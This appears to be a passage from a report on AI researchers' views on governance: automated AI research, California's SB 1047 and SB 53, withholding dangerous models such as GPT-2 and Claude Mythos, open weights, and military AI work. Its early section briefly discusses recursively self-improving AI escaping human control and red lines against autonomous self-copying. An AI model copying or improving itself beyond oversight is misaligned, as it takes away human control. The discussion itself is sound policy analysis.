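The answers correspond closely to choices that governments face. The UK's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* describes four options the government consulted on: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception for data mining, or creating an exception that lets creators opt out, combined with transparency rules. Researchers who chose explicit permission seem to favour licensing. But the survey didn't mention what licensing billions of web pages would cost or whether small developers could afford it, and some supporters might settle for an opt-out if they knew the cost.

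### Interviews about automated AI research

Surveys rarely record why people choose their answers. In the late summer of 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about automated AI research, in which AI systems contribute meaningfully to building the next frontier models. If each generation of these systems built a better one, progress might accelerate beyond human control.

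The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven had written papers on self-improving AI or related subjects, eight had taken part in relevant workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The team asked those earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier companies and four had left one (the team counted xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

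Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason was that it would make other dangers arrive sooner, and some form of this idea came up in 18 interviews. The fear that institutions would adapt too slowly came up in 17. Six participants worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead that nobody could close. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively.

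The team recruited people who had thought about the subject and aimed to understand their reasoning, not to measure a consensus, so the results do not show that 80% of AI researchers think this way. The counts are also rough, because one author developed the themes alone and the team used the AI model Claude to help sort participants into positions on some questions.

Participants disagreed about whether the public would ever get access to these systems. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced coding and research models increasingly for themselves. The detailed results show less support for this view. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers. A company might keep a model internal to stop rivals from benefiting from it,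 or because its limited computing power is more valuable for research than for serving customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But companies also need revenue to satisfy investors, and several participants thought the government would not let a company keep such a system to itself, including one who expected the FBI to raid the company.

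This matters for regulation because many rules take effect when a company releases a product. They would not cover a model that the company uses only internally to speed up development of its successor.

The team then asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. The example it gave some participants was an international treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Participants were split, and even supporters saw problems. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecaster pointed out that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, becomes a poor measure of the danger it stands for. A company researcher thought that checking compliance would be extremely difficult. A vague rule against "self-improvement"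 might forbid ordinary tools, since software that makes other software run faster also improves AI. Timing is also difficult, because a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

Disclosure was more popular. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, often before anyone had asked about them, though only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The usual suggestions were to require companies to report how far they had automated their research, reveal more about the models they use internally and keep people in meaningful control. Disclosure appeals to people who are unsure what is coming, because it commits them to very little. For the same reason, it isn't enough for people who expect rapid acceleration. A report that a company has automated its research is useful only if somebody has the power to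 act on it before the next model is finished.

Company and university researchers differed most over whether explosive progress was plausible. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, and all of them said they regularly discussed it at work, with encouragement from company leaders. Academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, and another said that academics who raise it risk being ridiculed as crackpots. A professor from China described similar scepticism there and said that Chinese companies cared mainly about applications and making money.

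Each group explained why it thought the other was mistaken. A company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false, and another thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor acknowledged that scepticism is part of academic culture. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors, and participants from the companies admitted that the people who leave universities to join them are the believers in rapid progress. Both explanations could be true. A legislator who consulted only one group would get a distorted picture of how urgent the field thinks the problem is.

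### California's SB 1047

Survey respondents can each imagine a different rule when asked about regulation. In 2024, researchers debated a specific bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, and some of the field's best-known figures took opposite sides.

The final version of the bill regulated models instead of uses, and covered those that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a very high threshold of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and the law would have protected staff who reported dangers.

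In August 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed a letter supporting California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They thought the next generation of AI could pose severe risks and considered the bill light regulation for risks of that size. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, citing the dangers of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI, Google and Meta had objected to it, so many of these people were disagreeing with their current or former employers.

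Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who led the creation of the image collection ImageNet, opposed the bill in an article for Fortune. She feared it would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Developers who could be held responsible for what others did with modified versions of their models would have good reason not to release them, and universities that rely on such models would suffer. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also signed open letters against the bill.

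Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to regulating models at all. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so the law should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. The analogy works if the danger comes from what people build around a model, but much less well if the model itself can give a novice expert help with a weapon or act on its own, as the bill's supporters feared.

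The supporters had a good answer to part of Li's case, because the $100 million threshold exempted practically every university and small company, and the amended shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled. But the bill could still have harmed universities indirectly if Meta had responded by not releasing its largest models. LeCun worked for Meta and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, so both had an interest in the outcome, whereas the employees who signed had more to lose than to gain from annoying their employers.

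Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

The letters don't show which side had more support among researchers, and no survey appears to have asked them about the bill. A hundred company employees are a small fraction of those companies' AI staff. Most researchers in the UCL survey, which ran while the legislature was considering the bill, wanted advanced AI models to be open-source, though the survey didn't define the term. Li's argument would probably have appealed to many of them. Many also thought that creators should be responsible for the effects of their systems, so the case for the bill might have appealed to them too.

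### Laws and proposals since the veto

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and others for advice. Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led a group that reported in June 2025. The group recommended more transparency, outside assessment of risks, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement.

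Li, one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, had therefore helped lay the groundwork for a law on frontier models. She had always said that she favoured some regulation, and a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't expose the developer of an open model to lawsuits over what others do with it. Bengio and Hinton backed New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. SB 1047's supporters and opponents seem to come closest to agreeing on disclosure, which was also the measure that most appealed to the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed while SB 53 was passing through the legislature.

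Some researchers have since asked for much more. In 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined the 400 scientists calling for an international regulator, and company employees asked the US government for tools to pace AI development. People who sign a call for a regulator can still disagree about its powers. It might collect safety plans, as California does, or decide which models a company may train. The motor analogy would be a much stronger argument against the second kind of regulator than against the first.

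## Review before publication and withholding hazardous research

AI researchers disagree about whether they should sometimes withhold their work to prevent misuse. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help people fix the flaws or exploit them, and whoever publishes it can't choose its users. Researchers call this the dual-use problem. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use as the malicious reuse of research developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes accidental harms, such as a translation program that reproduces sexist stereotypes, and work whose main purpose is harmful.

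### From impact statements to secrecy

| Measure | How it works | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Authors describe the possible benefits and harms of their work in the paper | Everything |
| Conference ethics review | Advisers assess papers that reviewers have flagged, and may ask for changes or advise rejection | Everything in the papers that pass |
| Pre-publication review | Someone checks a paper's possible harms before it becomes public | Whatever the reviewers allow |
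| Staged release | Developers publish weaker versions first and stronger ones later | Everything, eventually |
| Release to chosen users | Developers give the model or code only to people they have vetted | Usually a description |
| No publication | The work stays inside the laboratory | Nothing |

A researcher can accept any one of these measures and still reject the next. Someone willing to write an impact statement, which doesn't restrict publication, may object to an ethics panel that can turn a paper down. Someone else may accept the panel but not review before publication, which can stop anyone from seeing a paper. Authors have often already posted a paper online by the time a conference reviews it. Supporters of review don't necessarily want delays, because a review can end with a request to add a warning. Staged release eventually gives everyone the same model. Release to chosen users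 may never do so, and it lets the developer decide whom to trust. Even people who accept that may oppose secrecy, because defenders can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of.

### GPT-2 and the 2019 survey

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into a plausible news article. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version and withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others thought the field needed practice at making such decisions, since later models might be more dangerous.

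Zhang and colleagues carried out the GovAI survey in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. They found that 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review by machine learning institutions for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". If all 524 respondents answered the question, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the majority is unlikely to be due to sampling error. It is less clear how much review they wanted, because almost any research has some chance of an adverse impact. Some respondents may have had routine checks in mind, and others a review of only the rare alarming paper.

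The team also asked which parts of their research people should share: the high-level description of the methods, the results, the code, the data and the trained model. For every part, most respondents thought the field should at least encourage sharing. The strictest answer, that researchers must share the part every time, was chosen by 84% for the high-level description but only 22% for the trained model.

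Openness and pre-publication review each had majority support. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43% (84 + 59 − 100) thought that researchers must always describe their methods and also supported pre-publication review. These views are compatible because reviewers can make exceptions to a general practice of sharing. They could hold back a trained model, or ask the authors to remove some of the code, and still let them outline their methods.

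The two views conflict only when the outline itself is dangerous, for instance because it reveals a simple new way to break encryption. Anyone who took "every time" literally would still have to publish the outline. Respondents probably had more ordinary papers in mind, and the survey can't show how many would have made an exception.

Nearly four fifths of respondents did not say that researchers must always share trained models, so most answers were compatible with what OpenAI was doing at the time. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products. Those researchers' employers now make most decisions about releasing powerful models.

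### Impact statements at NeurIPS

A few months after the survey, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences from which the GovAI team had drawn its respondents, tried the mildest measure. It required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure", according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no impact.

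A poor impact statement was not enough to get a paper rejected, but reviewers could flag a submission for ethical concerns. Flagged papers that were technically strong went to a pool of ethics advisers, who saw only 13. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact section or removed problematic datasets. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 impact statements from that year, so the advisers saw about one paper for every 146 statements. Where the problem was a dataset, the concern may have been more about the people whose data the authors had used than about misuse of the results, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a conference could screen for dual use.

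*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analysed 300 such statements by theme. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, among other subjects, and some recommended ways to reduce the harm. They differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted.

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked 50 researchers about the new requirement to include a broader impact statement in NeurIPS papers. Most had submitted a paper to the conference. The researchers were nonchalant about the statement but also called it a burden, although the majority had spent less than two hours on it. Since a paper takes months, they may have objected less to the time than to doing an unfamiliar task with little guidance. They were unsure how the statements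 would be assessed and wanted to see examples. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about negative impacts.

The evidence from these two surveys is too weak to show that researchers support review only when they don't have to take part in it. One survey had 50 volunteer respondents and the other had 524 respondents, and writing a statement oneself is different from having one's institution check a paper for danger.

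### Surveys on dual-use research

In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, Michael and colleagues found that 59% agreed it is unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse. Kaffee and colleagues point out that this was the only question in the survey that touched on dual use, so they surveyed people in the field about misuse that same year.

The survey was open to anyone in the field from April to the end of June 2022, and the team advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who started it, only 48 finished. Most of the others stopped after the opening questions about themselves. Nearly all of the 48 worked in Europe or North America, and 62.5% were academics, most often PhD students.

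Of the respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When the team asked what they did to prevent misuse, the most common answer was that they did nothing (31.8%). A further 22.7% tried to choose tasks they considered hard to misuse. One described picking "niche tasks" and hoping nobody could generalise them into something harmful. Others wrote ethics statements or limited access to their code and data. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

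In a sample of 48, 31.8% is at most 15 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points on the 46% figure. This sample wasn't random, and people who already cared about misuse were presumably more likely to finish a questionnaire about it. Not all respondents did care, as one wrote "Please don't ruin science" in the comments. Taking no steps against misuse isn't always careless, since some research has hardly any harmful use to prevent. But the respondents as a group rated the field as vulnerable to misuse, so some of those who took no steps probably had reason to worry.

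Respondents mostly considered misuse while choosing an idea or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues think this is partly too early, because harms are often easier to see once the code or model exists. They propose a checklist of eight questions for authors. Four are about whether others could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people, and another is about whether an ethics board has reviewed it for dual use. They also describe an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which a board reviewed research proposals before the work started. Researchers changed their proposals in response, which is much easier than changing a finished project, but the board has to judge something that nobody has built yet.

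### Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The strictest restrictions now come from companies, and they apply to models more than to papers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company gave it only to a consortium of technology companies, through Project Glasswing. Members could use it to strengthen their own code before attackers had anything similar.

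Anthropic withheld the model but was open about almost everything else. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Many GovAI respondents had made the same distinction seven years earlier, when they insisted that researchers describe their methods but didn't insist that they share the trained model.

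The company said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison, who did not have access, wrote that he could accept the restriction because he found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time.

Anthropic widened access in steps, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and later let security teams and life scientists apply for access through verification programmes. By November 2026 it was offering one underlying model in two forms. Anybody could use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, while only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore no longer withheld the whole model from the public, only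 some of its capabilities.

This only works while the company runs the model on computers it controls or monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (its learned parameters), run a copy without the developer's filters and train it further. To limit misuse of such a model, the developer has to change what it can do before releasing the weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, says Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The previous Kimi model had scored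 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the released model was still far better at hacking.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of this frank and unusual for a product launch, but adds that outsiders could not check the numbers before the weights came out in November. Moonshot may have had more than one motive. InternetUA reports that the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities only the week before.

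### Can reviewers foresee harm?

The argument for reviewing research and withholding the dangerous part holds only if reviewers can tell in advance which work would do harm, withholding it delays the people who would misuse it, and the benefit of the delay outweighs the harm to defenders and science.

People who build a technology are well placed to see how it might go wrong. Kaffee's respondents readily listed harmful uses for their own research, from fraud to censorship. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the vulnerability of applied language technology at 4.3 and that of text search and mining at 2.7, so they evidently thought they could tell risky work from safer work.

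But listing possible harms is much easier than estimating how likely they are. Kaffee and colleagues cite a 2009 article in which Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argue that nobody can predict which scientific advances will have harmful applications. GPT-2 is one example that supports their argument. OpenAI expected people to use it for propaganda and spam, but had found little sign of either by the time it published the full model.

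The premise is more plausible for trained models, because developers can test them. Anthropic could check whether Mythos was able to break into software by giving it some software and observing what it did. Nobody can run that kind of test on a paper that describes a new training method.

Tests still need a standard for what counts as too dangerous, and developers have tended to compare a model with whatever is already available. OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard shifts as new models come out, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that push the limit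 of cyber capabilities, but that standard shifts in the same way. If every developer promises only not to exceed the current maximum, each slightly riskier release raises the maximum for the next.

### Does withholding delay misuse?

Withholding a result does little good if someone else can soon reproduce it. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, two recent master's graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Reproducing a frontier model costs far more, but several competitors can afford it.

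Marchant and Pope also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on a line of research internationally. A company that holds back a model on its own can't stop a rival abroad, so at most it gains time, and perhaps not much. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can bring China's best models to within a few months of the American frontier.

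Withholding research for a few months may give defenders enough time to patch an important program. The case for withholding therefore still holds, but it is weaker than some advocates would like and depends on how defenders use the time.

### Is the delay worth the cost?

Open-weight models divided the industry in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 200 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

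The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that others can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that restriction would make people less safe. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses first. Outsiders can examine an open model and repair its faults, but they may be unable to detect some failures in a closed one. If everyone depends on a handful of closed models, a single breach could do enormous damage.

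Amodei agreed with much of the letter and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights. He thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the results should settle the matter.

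Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories build products on open models or rent out the computers that run them, and some, including Google and OpenAI, keep their own best models closed. Anthropic competes with open models that cost much less. Their arguments therefore have to be judged on the merits, and the case for withholding seems to depend on the danger. Defenders can repair software within days or weeks of learning about a flaw, so a head start of a few months helps them a lot, and permanent secrecy would mostly protect bad code. In biology, a delay of a few months would barely help, so a long delay is much easier to justify than a short one.

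A developer can release a withheld model later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to wait when it is unclear whether a release would do harm. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because the harm to science grows the longer a model is withheld. Researchers without access can't check the developer's results or study how the model fails, and the developer decides which critics are trustworthy enough to be given access.

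### Researchers' views on open weights

The best survey evidence on this dispute comes from before it began, when a majority of respondents to the UCL survey of 2024 favoured open-source models. Some people in the field call a model open-source if its weights are published, while others also require the training data and code. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that a majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. Many of them may have favoured open models mainly because universities could use them for research without a company's permission.

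No survey since then appears to have asked a comparable group of researchers about open weights. The July 2026 letter can't replace such a survey. Organisations with many researchers signed it, including Hugging Face and the non-profit EleutherAI, but their employees may not all agree with it.

Some specialists now reject the choice between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which developers could release a model more openly if they had assessed its risks rigorously. It also found that developers have no shared standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. A tiered scheme would suit people who gave the majority answers in 2019, though someone would still have to set the threshold for each tier.

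The 2024 majority for open models may not have lasted. Those respondents answered almost two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos, and at the time no openly available model could hack nearly as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro can. Some who wanted advanced models to be open-source might now make an exception for the few that can break into a company's network, but their answers to a single question about "advanced AI models" don't show how many would.

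## Military uses of AI and work for defence agencies

A company that keeps a model's weights private decides who can use the model. Some AI researchers think armies and intelligence agencies should be allowed to use it only for certain purposes, or not at all. Some would refuse military funding for any kind of work.

### Uses, customers and funders

People can object to how AI is used (such as in a weapon that chooses its own targets), to who buys it (such as an army or a spy agency), or to who funds the work (such as a defence ministry that gives research grants). These objections are easy to confuse because all three apply to an ordinary weapons contract.

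Researchers may object to autonomous weapons, to helping armies at all, or to taking military money, and one objection can apply without the others. If a start-up with private investors builds a drone that finds and shoots intruders by itself and sells it to a mining company, no army or defence ministry is involved, but anyone who opposes lethal autonomous weapons will oppose this one. If a software company gives an army a free program that schedules appointments in its hospitals, the use is harmless and no military money changes hands, so only someone who refuses to help armies at all would object. If a mathematician takes a defence ministry grant to study why neural networks learn and publishes everything, the ministry learns nothing that other readers don't, but a researcher who considers the money tainted would turn it down. The same objection would apply to the GovAI survey, which was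 partly funded by the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense pays for social science.

A contract that forbids autonomous weapons would satisfy a researcher who objects only to that use, but not one who won't work for an army on any terms.

### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked GovAI respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, surveillance technologies for its intelligence agencies, or logistics algorithms for its military. Each respondent answered about two of the three, picked at random. Zhang and colleagues described the weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them.

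| Kind of work | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Neither | Support | Number asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | 16% | 14% | 7% | 306 |
| Surveillance technologies | 20% | 21% | 26% | 28% | 289 |
| Logistics algorithms | 6% | 8% | 36% | 44% | 281 |

Among the researchers surveyed, 74% opposed work on autonomous weapons, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while only 14% opposed work on logistics. Both questions concerned work for the military, so the 60-point gap means that most of these researchers were objecting to the weapons and not to the military itself. Even the 14% may include some who objected to a use, because the logistics question mentioned storing and moving weapons as well as food. However, a researcher might personally refuse to work for the military without opposing colleagues who do, and this question would not have measured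 that.

Respondents were much more evenly divided on surveillance. The customer also changed, from the military to intelligence agencies, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the customer or the use. Views also varied with respondents' backgrounds. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), those with a first degree from Europe averaged −0.52 on surveillance and those with one from China averaged 0.21, though these groups had only 67 and 43 members. On average, every group the team reported opposed autonomous weapons.

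### Would they resign?

Respondents who opposed a kind of work then chose, from a list, the actions they would take if their own organisation decided to do it. The percentages below are shares of everyone who answered about that kind of work, including those who did not oppose it and so never saw the list.

| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
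| Express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly in the media or online | 25% | 14% | 3% |

Fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would do nothing. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and most respondents worked at universities, where many had probably never faced such a decision. The survey also combined resigning with threatening to resign, even though a threat is a much smaller step.

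*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Project Maven as a Pentagon initiative that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of selecting targets. Google had an 18-month contract for some of the work. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was narrower than the employees' objection to the whole line of business, and it left Google free to sell the military other things.

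In the GovAI survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, about two for every three who would sign a petition. At Google, thousands signed a petition against Project Maven and several employees left. Even thirty resignations would have been only one for every hundred signatures. The comparison is rough because Maven was not an autonomous weapon in the survey's sense, many signatories were not AI researchers, nobody counted private threats to quit, and Google gave way before most of its critics had to decide whether to leave. But the gap is so large that the 31% is better read as a measure of how strongly researchers felt than as a forecast of how many would leave.

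The figure for avoiding a project is easier to believe, because asking for a different assignment carries little risk and nobody outside the company needs to know. It may even be too low, because someone who is neutral about other people building surveillance tools could still prefer not to build them, and neutral respondents were not asked what they would do.

Zhang and colleagues also asked directly about Maven. Among respondents, 59% supported Google's decision to drop the contract, about 9% opposed it and 23% were neutral. The question mentioned computer vision "to support military operations" but not drones or targets, so some of the neutral respondents may not have known what the project involved.

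### The Georgetown survey

A few months later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI professionals at AI companies about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. The results seem to contradict GovAI's. They appear in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), whose title quotes two of the answers.

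The team used LinkedIn to find people with skills such as machine learning who worked at companies with many such staff in six US metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, New York and Seattle. Between March and May 2020 it emailed about 4,000 of them, and 160 (4%) responded. Most worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and engineering was the most common activity. The respondents resembled the people invited in employer size and location, but their opinions may have differed from those of the 96% who did not respond. The team also tried an invitation that did not mention defence or national security and saw no clear change in the response rate. However, each trial went to about 300 people and only 3% to 6% responded, so the team could have detected only a very large effect.

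Of the 140 people who answered the general question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. When asked to give the most convincing reason to do such work in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country. For the most convincing reason not to, 59% mentioned doing harm. When choosing from a list of benefits instead, respondents most often chose "interesting problems", and a majority also chose access to unique resources, which suggests that their motives are less altruistic than their written answers imply. From a list of drawbacks, they most often chose discomfort with how the department might use their work. Many also disliked the paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. People with a positive view of defence work were more likely to choose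 clearances and limited budgets as drawbacks, while those with a negative view overwhelmingly chose the department's use of their work.

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. Two contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and the other with allies around the world. Two used augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, one for US forces and the other for allied forces. The fifth applied AI to the department's office work.

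Of those who read about disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to take part, compared with 81% for the global version. Only 42% were willing to work on the headsets for US combat. Across all five contracts the figure was 64%, which implies that a little over half were willing in the other two groups combined. The groups were tiny, with 19 people reading about the US headsets, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was still statistically significant. Whether a project served the United States alone or its allies too made no clear difference.

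These respondents were less concerned about how their work was funded than about how it would be used. A majority said they would be more willing to work on a project if the funding was only for basic research. Only 17% said they always knew who was funding their projects. Among those who did know, 56% considered the source at least moderately important when deciding whether to take part.

People who had already worked on defence projects were more positive than those who hadn't. In a commentary on the survey, CSET suggests that better communication could correct misconceptions, such as the belief that working with the department means building killer drones. Experience may well have reassured some people, but those who disliked the idea would have avoided such jobs from the start, and the survey can't show how much each explains the difference. Some respondents did say that concerns about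 the department had affected where they chose to work.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

In 2019, 74% of GovAI respondents opposed one kind of military work, but in 2020 fewer than a quarter of Georgetown respondents felt negative about working on defence projects. One explanation is that the surveys reached different people. The GovAI team invited conference authors around the world and heard mostly from academics, while the Georgetown team wrote to company staff in the United States.

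The GovAI results give this explanation little support. Respondents in industry opposed autonomous weapons about as strongly as those in academia, with averages of −1.29 and −1.31, and respondents with a first degree from the United States averaged −1.24. Being American or working for a company therefore seems to matter little on this question. Engineers who don't publish papers may still see it differently, since they were common in the Georgetown sample but scarce in the GovAI one.

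Differences between the questions explain more. The Georgetown team's general question specified a funder but no use, so respondents could imagine anything from weather forecasts to missiles, while the GovAI question specified a weapon. When the Georgetown team specified a combat use, willingness fell by about half, and when the GovAI team specified logistics, opposition almost disappeared. The Georgetown team also asked what people would be willing to do themselves, while the GovAI team asked what they thought of others doing it. No one in the Georgetown experiment was asked about an autonomous weapon. A headset for a soldier is a much milder test, so the survey shows that many AI professionals accept defence work, but not that they accept autonomous weapons.

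Later research has mostly supported the view that the industry is open to some defence work. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found similar attitudes to military AI among Silicon Valley employees, defence industry staff and university alumni. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares a second survey with the Georgetown one and concludes that in both, most technology professionals were comfortable with defence projects. This is a generous reading of the Georgetown survey. Most respondents were willing to join the particular project they read about, but more than half had read about disaster relief or office work, and only 38% felt positive about defence projects in general.

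### Anthropic's two limits

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon's demands on AI companies led to the biggest dispute over military work since Project Maven.

Anthropic did not object to having the military as a customer. It had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails between Amodei and a senior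 Pentagon official, later released in court, also show that they disagreed about guardrails, not access.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

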